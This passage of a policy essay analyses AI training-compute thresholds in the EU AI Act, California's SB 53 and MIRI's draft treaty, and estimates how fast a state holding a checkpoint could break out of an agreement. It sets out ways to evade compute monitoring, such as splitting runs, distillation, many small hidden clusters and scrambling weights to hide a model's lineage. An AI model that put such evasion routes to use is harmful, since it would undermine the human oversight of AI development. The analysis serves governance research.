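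Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a model, and must tell California about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could give some warning about strong unreleased checkpoints, but they go to California and are exempt from its public records law. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the act would be of little use against a breakout by the United States.

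The threshold may already be too high for its purpose, since Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

### MIRI's draft agreement

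In November 2025, MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft that would ban large training runs outright. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. The draft sets a stricter limit for "post-training", a term it uses more broadly than usual to cover any further training of a model created before the agreement, including more pretraining.

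| Compute used in the run | Pretraining a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

To get approval, a developer would have to hand over its training code, which could use only methods on an approved list, and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. The coalition's technical body could ask for checkpoints during the run and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

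The draft lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone could download many of these, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications. They also judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That judgement is less safe now that OpenAI's best released model scores 176 on the capability index, up from about 150 at the time. An agreement signed today would let states keep the newer models and add up to 10^23 FLOP of training to each.

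The draft also sets its limits for each run, and Article IV gives no method for adding up successive runs on the same model. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would total nine times the limit on further training, though inspectors could refuse to approve them. A hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP would total almost ten times the limit, and none would need approval.

### Why the draft's limits are so low

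MIRI says in a separate post that its researchers would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it has been trained, which may be too late. Developers can estimate compute beforehand, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Researchers can predict how loss falls as compute rises, but only for fixed methods and data, and they can't reliably infer a model's abilities from its loss. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

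They also expect an agreement to take a year or two to come into force. If progress is threefold a year, the usual estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when they wrote the draft. The researchers accept that low limits are harder to enforce, because a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is much harder to notice than one of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000.

One reader replied that the draft would meet political resistance because its ban starts far below the levels at which the EU and California begin to regulate. The reader also suspected that the EU and California had based those levels on what was politically possible rather than on a safety analysis, and MIRI agreed.

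### R1 and Composer 2 under each rule

DeepSeek reported R1's added training in chip-hours, so applying these rules to it requires a conversion. The European Commission recommends this formula:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

DeepSeek's H800 chips have the same peak rate as the H100, about 990 trillion operations per second. At full speed, 147,000 chip-hours would come to 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The actual figure is that total multiplied by the utilisation, which is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves.

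| Utilisation | R1's added compute |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the Commission's worked examples | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 35%, about the rate in V3's pretraining | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 2 to 4%, implied by the number of tokens | 0.9 to 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The last row scales up the earlier estimate for R1-Zero, which multiplied the number of attempts by their probable length. It is probably closest to the amount of arithmetic the chips did. If V3 had existed before MIRI's agreement, the draft would have banned R1's training under the first two estimates. Under the third estimate, the training would have needed approval or might not have been supervised at all. Negotiators would have to specify how to count RL, since the method can change the count more than tenfold.

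R1 falls below both laws' compute thresholds by any of these estimates. V3 and R1 together used at most 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold and less than 4% of California's. If another company had trained R1 from V3, it would have added at most 8% to V3's compute, far less than the one-third test requires.

Composer 2 is a clearer case because, on either of two estimates, Cursor added more than a third of Kimi's compute, which would make Cursor responsible for the modified model under the Commission's guidelines. If Cursor's published share refers to FLOP, it added 1.8 × 10^25 to Kimi's 5.9 × 10^24, for a total of 2.4 × 10^25, well above the systemic-risk threshold. If the share refers to chip time and Cursor's chips did a fifth as much arithmetic per hour as Moonshot's, it added only about 3.5 × 10^24, for a total of 9.4 × 10^24, just below the threshold. These totals leave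 out Moonshot's own RL, for which there is no figure and which might make up the difference.

| Rule | R1's added training | Composer 2's added training |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not caught | Passes the one-third test, and probably the systemic-risk threshold |
| California's SB 53 | Not caught | Not caught |
| MIRI's draft | Banned, subject to approval or free, depending on the method of counting | Banned, at 35 to 180 times the limit |

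On the chip-time reading, Composer 2.5 exceeds the EU's threshold only because the EU counts inherited compute. Cursor added about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but including Kimi's compute brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25, which is above it. Cursor might still argue that Composer isn't a general-purpose model, because the Commission exempts models that are competent only at a narrow set of tasks.

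### What 16 chips can do

MIRI's draft would limit unmonitored chips as well as training runs. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. In an online discussion of the draft, one critic called this too strict and calculated how long 16 chips would need for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest at the time. With each chip performing 10^15 operations per second at 50% utilisation, the time is

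5 × 10^26 / (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years

The critic suggested allowing about 64 chips. Even if training methods became ten times as efficient, a cluster of that size would need about 50 years to match the frontier.

The authors replied that most of the disagreement comes from the choice of target, because they want to prevent runs of 10^24 FLOP and not only runs of 5 × 10^26. They added that an H100 can work about twice as fast with less precise numbers. On those assumptions, 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years.

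Someone who already has a good checkpoint needs much less. At the critic's speed, the time to add 10^23 FLOP is

10^23 / (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

At the authors' speed, the training would take about 72 days. A cluster that would take centuries to train a frontier model from scratch could do all the further training that the draft allows on an existing model in two and a half to five months. The owner would break the agreement by not reporting the run, but inspectors would not be watching the chips. Similarly, based on chip-hours, sixteen H800s would take about 383 days to do R1's added training, compared with 20 years to train its base model, V3.

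Memory is a tighter constraint than speed for the largest models. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. A checkpoint with Adam's averages, such as the one Ai2 described, takes about 12 bytes per parameter, so they could fit at most about 100 billion parameters, before counting the other data that training needs. V3 would need 8 terabytes. The owner could keep some of this data in ordinary computer memory, which is slower, or train only a small set of extra weights, which limits how much the model can change.

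A state could get around both constraints by using many small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices and could in principle add 10^23 FLOP in a day and a half, or 10^24 in about two weeks. The draft forbids linking unmonitored clusters for a shared task, but RL suits this arrangement because data centres can generate attempts separately, as Cursor's did. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. The coalition would depend heavily on whistleblowers, chip sales records and intelligence agencies to catch cheating on this scale.

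### The case for counting inherited compute

Counting only new compute would make limits easy to avoid. A company could stop a run just below the limit, save the checkpoint and let a partner continue from it. Counting the total compute used to train a model closes this loophole and treats identical models the same way, however many companies trained them.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that regulators should count only pretraining compute. They wrote that the established formulas linking compute to performance concern pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. They added that many companies fine-tune the same model, so measuring every version again would be a heavy burden.

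The argument about size no longer holds, since Cursor may have used three times as much compute as it inherited. The concern about the burden is still reasonable, and the Commission's one-third test addresses it by exempting small modifications. But the test can miss a series of modifications by different companies. Suppose four companies in turn, starting from V3, each add just under a third of the compute in the model they receive. The total rises from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to 4.4, 5.9, 7.8 and finally 10.4 × 10^24. The last model is above the systemic-risk threshold, though no company added a full third. However, the Commission treats the one-third figure as only indicative, and it can also place a model in the systemic-risk class because of its capabilities.

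A company could also get around a cumulative count through distillation, which means training a new model, starting from random weights, on an old model's answers. The EU would count the compute used to generate the answers if they were private, but not the compute used to train the old model. Distillation saves less than continuing from the old model's checkpoint, because the company would still have to pay to train the new model.

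Cumulative counting also misses improvements that take little extra compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. R1's training raised V3's total by at most 8%, but it made the model far better at competition mathematics. A limit on total compute that allowed V3 would almost certainly have allowed R1 too.

### Proving what a model was built from

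Regulators can count inherited compute only if they know a model's history. Inspectors who are present when a run begins can easily tell whether it starts from random weights. An untrained model gives roughly the same probability to every token, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens its loss is about ln(100,000), or 11.5. A model that resumes from a good checkpoint starts far lower, perhaps around 2. A developer could scramble part of the model to raise the initial loss, but the loss would then fall suspiciously fast. This check would matter under MIRI's draft, because a developer who passed off an old model as a new one could use ten times as much compute.

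Inspectors would find it much harder to establish how much compute went into a checkpoint before they arrived. A developer could falsify the records or claim that the checkpoint was older than the agreement. If inspectors had the files of both the checkpoint and the model they suspected it was trained from, they could compare the weights, which usually stay more similar to those of the parent model than chance would explain. But the owner could defeat a simple comparison by rearranging the model's internal units, which wouldn't change its output. And if the parent was a secret model, inspectors would have nothing to compare the checkpoint with.

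MIRI's separate limit on further training mostly avoids this problem, because inspectors only have to measure the new run. But the limit is the same for every existing model, so a state that secretly held the strongest checkpoint could add the same 10^23 FLOP as everyone else and finish with the strongest model.

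## Breakout time estimated with and without a checkpoint

Dividing the compute for a whole training run by the speed of the available chips gives the simplest estimate of breakout time. For a state that holds a checkpoint, this counts work that somebody has already done and leaves out other work that the state still has to do. A fuller estimate corrects both errors:

breakout time ≈ preparation time + (A + E) / (N × p × u)

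A is the compute for the added training and E is the compute for experiments. N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each chip, and u is the utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieve. If the state starts from random weights, A is the compute for the whole run, so the same formula covers both cases.

### What each term includes

Preparation means the work that more chips do not speed up, such as building RL tasks and graders. It could take a state that has only the weights months.

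Experiments are the smaller runs engineers use to choose the learning rate, data mixture and rewards, and the runs that fail. At the leading companies they may well use more compute than the final runs. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips at 40% utilisation costs about $140 million, so Anthropic's quarterly spending would pay for about 70 such runs. Much of that money goes on serving customers, but final training runs can still account for only a small part of the total. A state that repeats a published recipe needs fewer experiments than a company inventing a new one.

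E should leave out any experiments that can run during the preparation period. In 60 days, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so a state with that many chips could probably finish its experiments while engineers were still building graders. A state with 2,000 chips could perform only 4 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time and might have to delay the main run.

Utilisation is much lower in RL (probably 2 to 4% for R1) than in pretraining, so dividing the FLOP of an RL run by the pretraining speed can underestimate the run's duration by more than a factor of ten. Measuring the inherited share in chip time avoids this problem because chip time already includes the extra hours that RL takes.

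### Why more chips cannot shorten RL indefinitely

RL proceeds in rounds. Each round needs attempts from the model as the previous round left it, so it cannot begin until that round is more or less finished. More chips allow more attempts in each round, but they do not make a single long attempt much faster, because the model writes its tokens one after another. This sets a minimum:

shortest RL time ≈ number of rounds × time for one attempt

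The minimum time is low for training on short mathematics problems. DeepSeek's 10,400 updates for R1-Zero took 198 hours, an average of 69 seconds each. Software tasks take much longer. At an assumed 80 tokens a second, an attempt of 300,000 tokens takes just over an hour, and compiling and testing the code adds to that. A thousand rounds of one hour each would take 42 days, however many chips the state had.

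Developers can reduce this time by starting new attempts before the slowest old ones finish, which means training on some attempts by a slightly outdated model. They can also use more attempts per round and fewer rounds, although each extra attempt helps less. But the minimum time rises again as models move on to tasks that take many hours, such as those in Grok 4.7's RL.

### A 10^26 FLOP run on large and small clusters

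Suppose that a state needs a model whose training totals 10^26 FLOP. Rounding an H100's peak speed to 10^15 operations per second, 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. Training from scratch takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The table compares this with three inherited shares: 95%, as for R1, and the 25% and 15% reported for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. It repeats the calculation for 2,000 chips, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The 60 days of preparation are illustrative, and the table leaves out experiments and the minimum time for RL.

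| Inherited share | 100,000 chips: training | With preparation | 2,000 chips: training | With preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 29 days | 89 days | 1,450 days | 1,510 days |
| 95% | 1.4 days | 61 days | 72 days | 132 days |
| 25% | 22 days | 82 days | 1,090 days | 1,150 days |
| 15% | 25 days | 85 days | 1,230 days | 1,290 days |

The time saved is the inherited compute divided by the speed of the cluster. With 100,000 chips, even the best checkpoint in the table saves only 27 days, and preparation takes up most of the time that is left. With 2,000 chips, the same checkpoint saves almost four years. A small cluster could complete the project in a little over four months with this checkpoint, but would have no realistic prospect of doing so without one. (The 16-chip cluster allowed by MIRI's draft treaty is an extreme case.)

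With a checkpoint that supplies only 15 or 25% of the compute, the small cluster would still need more than three years. The state therefore needs both a strong checkpoint and a goal it can reach with little added training. R1 met the second condition, but a state that took over a leading model in late 2026 would be closer to Cursor's position, with the easy gains from RL already made.

The minimum time for RL narrows the gap between the large and small clusters. Suppose all the added training in the 95% case is RL and needs a thousand one-hour rounds. Training on the large cluster then takes 42 days instead of 1.4, for a total of 102 days with preparation. The small cluster's total is still 132 days, because its 72 days of training already exceed the minimum. Having 50 times as many chips would therefore save the state only 30 days. If the state also had to run experiments after the preparation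 period, using as much compute as the added training, the totals would be about 103 days for the large cluster and 205 for the small one.

These figures probably understate the value of a checkpoint to an inexperienced state, because they assume 60 days of preparation in every case, and pretraining from scratch takes more preparation.

### Why the value of a checkpoint falls

A stored checkpoint keeps its capability, but training an equally capable model takes less compute as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute required falls about sixfold a year. It applies the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to 1,324 test results from 179 models. At that rate, a developer would need about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to match a year-old base model that originally took 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

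The next table shows how long 2,000 H100s would take to remake the same base model under both the sixfold estimate and the older threefold one.

| Age of the checkpoint | At threefold progress | At sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| New | 723 days | 723 days |
| One year | 241 days | 121 days |
| Two years | 80 days | 20 days |

After one year at the sixfold rate, the time on 100,000 chips falls from two weeks to about two and a half days. By then, having the old checkpoint would hardly matter to a state with a large cluster.

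The sixfold figure probably exaggerates how fast a base model loses value. Ho and colleagues compare finished models, so their estimate presumably includes improvements in post-training, which the owner of an old base model can also use. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* applies its threefold figure only to pretraining, so that figure is the better guide here.

A single yearly rate also hides large differences between methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, points out that much of the past gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which current language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with model size. If other improvements behave similarly, a state with 2,000 chips would gain less from new methods than a company with a huge cluster, and an old checkpoint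 would stay useful to that state for longer.

A state without a checkpoint could also finish sooner by waiting for training methods to improve. With 2,000 chips, the run of 10^26 FLOP would take about four years if it started immediately. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the state would finish soonest, after 27 months, by waiting 16 months and then training for 11. At the sixfold rate, the fastest plan takes 20 months. The state could do its preparation while it waited, but it would have to learn the new methods as they appeared. Even the 20-month plan takes far longer than the 132 days the state would need with the 95% checkpoint.

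### How much compute do frontier models use?

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP may be higher than a state needs. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some had used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that he later clarified that the figure includes RL and other post-training.

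This was surprising partly because Anthropic had led people to expect larger runs. According to Willison (2025), the company said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan now goes further and thinks a developer that does not limit its own pace might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run.

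The published figure may not include all the compute that matters for estimating breakout time. If Anthropic built one Claude model by continuing the training of another, the figure could include the earlier model's compute or only the compute added later. Anthropic may also have used a larger model's answers as training data. IT之家 does not specify whether the figure includes the compute for either of these other models. If it leaves any of that compute out, a state without those models would need more compute than the published figure to repeat the run.

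The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on AI training costs, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models began with a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a low-precision number format, the work of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he lowered his guess to about 25,000 H100s. Outside estimates of training compute can evidently be wrong by a factor of two or more, and a breakout time estimated from compute alone would be wrong by the same factor.

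Nesov also thinks, based on the published loss curves, that Anthropic and OpenAI probably continue pretraining their existing models, and that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. This is only an informed guess, but if it is right, the strongest Claude model on sale was made using the shortcut.

backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov's reply was that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, remaking it would still take 10^26. That is a month's work for 100,000 H100s but four years' for 2,000. Nesov's answer therefore holds for small clusters that start from scratch. It gives no reassurance about a state that already has Fable's weights.

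The disclosure also affects regulation, because New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold. Anthropic has recommended since June that lawmakers lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish argues that this would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because Anthropic trains more efficiently. Outsiders cannot easily check that flattering claim, since other developers keep their figures secret. McCandlish acknowledges that publishing the information puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

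### Plan A and the secret project's first model

A plan for slowing AI development has to estimate how quickly a cheating state could catch up. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, is one of the most detailed attempts. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Governments would monitor nearly all AI chips and restrict dangerous advances in software, while computing power continued to grow. In the most open version, companies would publish their training code and algorithms but keep their weights secure.

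One member of the team behind the plan estimates that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute, and the team thinks the figure for the United States would be similar. Another member estimates a risk of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the agreement or is on course to. The plan's answer, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, is that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared projects.

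That answer depends on the model from which the secret project starts. The plan's authors estimate that under the most open version, a secret project could use 67% of the progress made through algorithms and data, because most of it would be public, but only 10% of the progress stored in model weights. They treat the two kinds of progress as equally important:

½ × 67% + ½ × 10% ≈ 38%

By this estimate, the project would have access to 38% of the relevant progress. If it already had the weights, the second figure would be 100% and the total would be about 84%.

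The 10% figure may be reasonable for theft by a foreign state. It is harder to defend when the cheating government has legal power over the company that made the model, although companies and courts may resist, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. Plan A would place American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, with each rival able to destroy the other's. This might also make it harder for a government to seize weights created during the agreement, but it would not affect copies the government had made before it.

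The starting model matters more as the declared projects grow. If the world had 20 million H100s, a secret project with 0.5% of them would have 100,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP from scratch in a month. If dangerous models took 10^28 FLOP, the same cluster would need almost eight years from scratch, but only 145 days with a checkpoint that supplied 95% of the compute. Plan A is designed to keep secret projects small relative to the training run.

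One comment in the online discussion argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give a secret project little strategic advantage under Plan A, because the declared projects would have so many more. This is a good argument about a race for dominance, but it is weaker for a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level, such as the ability to help create a biological weapon. A secret project that reached that level would be dangerous even if it were far behind the declared projects.

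Another commenter replying to backslashN concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that frontier models take less compute than people had thought and that better training algorithms are easier to find. The second point matters because Plan A would make those algorithms public. The commenter expects secret projects to be easier than the plan assumes and the pause to be shorter as a result.

### Forethought's objection to growing compute

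*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more concerned about an open collapse of the agreement. It calculates that total compute in the scenario would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that every tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. Two tenfold increases would therefore make it about 25 times as fast by 2033, and two more would make it about 600 times as fast by 2040. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

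A state that broke the agreement would also have a software advantage. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, including those the overseers judged too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a defector could adopt all the banned methods almost at once. With a checkpoint already trained under the agreement, it would have little left to prepare.

The factor of five is uncertain, but the objection does not depend on it. Even with the diminishing returns in Gan's model, a hundredfold increase would make progress ten times as fast, so a year's progress would take only about five weeks. The estimate of less than a day is harder to believe. If the improvements required RL on tasks lasting an hour or more, a few dozen rounds would take more than a day, however many chips were used. AI researchers might find methods that avoid this limit, but nobody can assume they would.

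Plan A relies on the threat that if one power cheated, the other would destroy its data centres. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. The cheating state could also copy its weights and research elsewhere before an attack, which would give it a head start in rebuilding.

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments would ban new computing capacity and let capabilities advance slowly through software. In the formula, N would not grow, but A would continue to fall. At the unregulated rates of threefold or sixfold a year, three years of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of 27 or 216, so the ban would help little unless governments also slowed software research. Forethought concedes that software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects, and that adding compute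 may be a safer way to make models more capable. It argues for starting with a hardware limit because governments could relax the limit later, but would find it very hard to dismantle data centres that companies had already built.

### What chips still limit

The number of chips is one of the few parts of the formula that outsiders can observe before training begins. Most AI chips are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records help to trace the others. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A rival could assume that the state had the best available checkpoint and use the chip count to calculate how much training the state could add in a given time.

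Chip ownership can be a misleading measure of a developer's computing power, because companies rent chips to one another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power each developer uses for research and for serving customers, whoever owns the chips. Changes in algorithms are much harder to track. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence on how much AI speeds up the company's research, reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for Anthropic's own researchers.

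The number of chips a state has also limits how fast it can learn from experiments. An experiment of 10^24 FLOP takes about seven hours on 100,000 H100s and two weeks on 2,000. Running twenty in sequence would take six days on the large cluster and more than nine months on the small one. A state with few chips would have to rely on smaller tests, whose results do not always hold at full scale.

AI assistance does not remove this limit. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineers about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work, and better algorithms also require compute for experiments. According to 机器之心, Kaplan said compute is perhaps still the most important resource in AI research. Chips are also necessary for generating attempts during RL and for running the finished system. A state with 2,000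 chips can run only a fiftieth as many copies of a model as a state with 100,000, which matters if it wants the copies to do research.

A limit on total compute would therefore restrict more than a limit on individual runs. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest restricting all the compute that a company uses to make its models more capable. They would exempt some safety research and the serving of outside customers, and would accept counting some harmless work to make it harder for companies to relabel capabilities work as exempt. Inspectors would need to know how companies divide their compute. This division is one of three kinds of measurement that Anthropic publishes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor these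 measurements. Under such a limit, continued training from a checkpoint and the experiments needed to prepare for it would count toward the same allowance as a new pretraining run.
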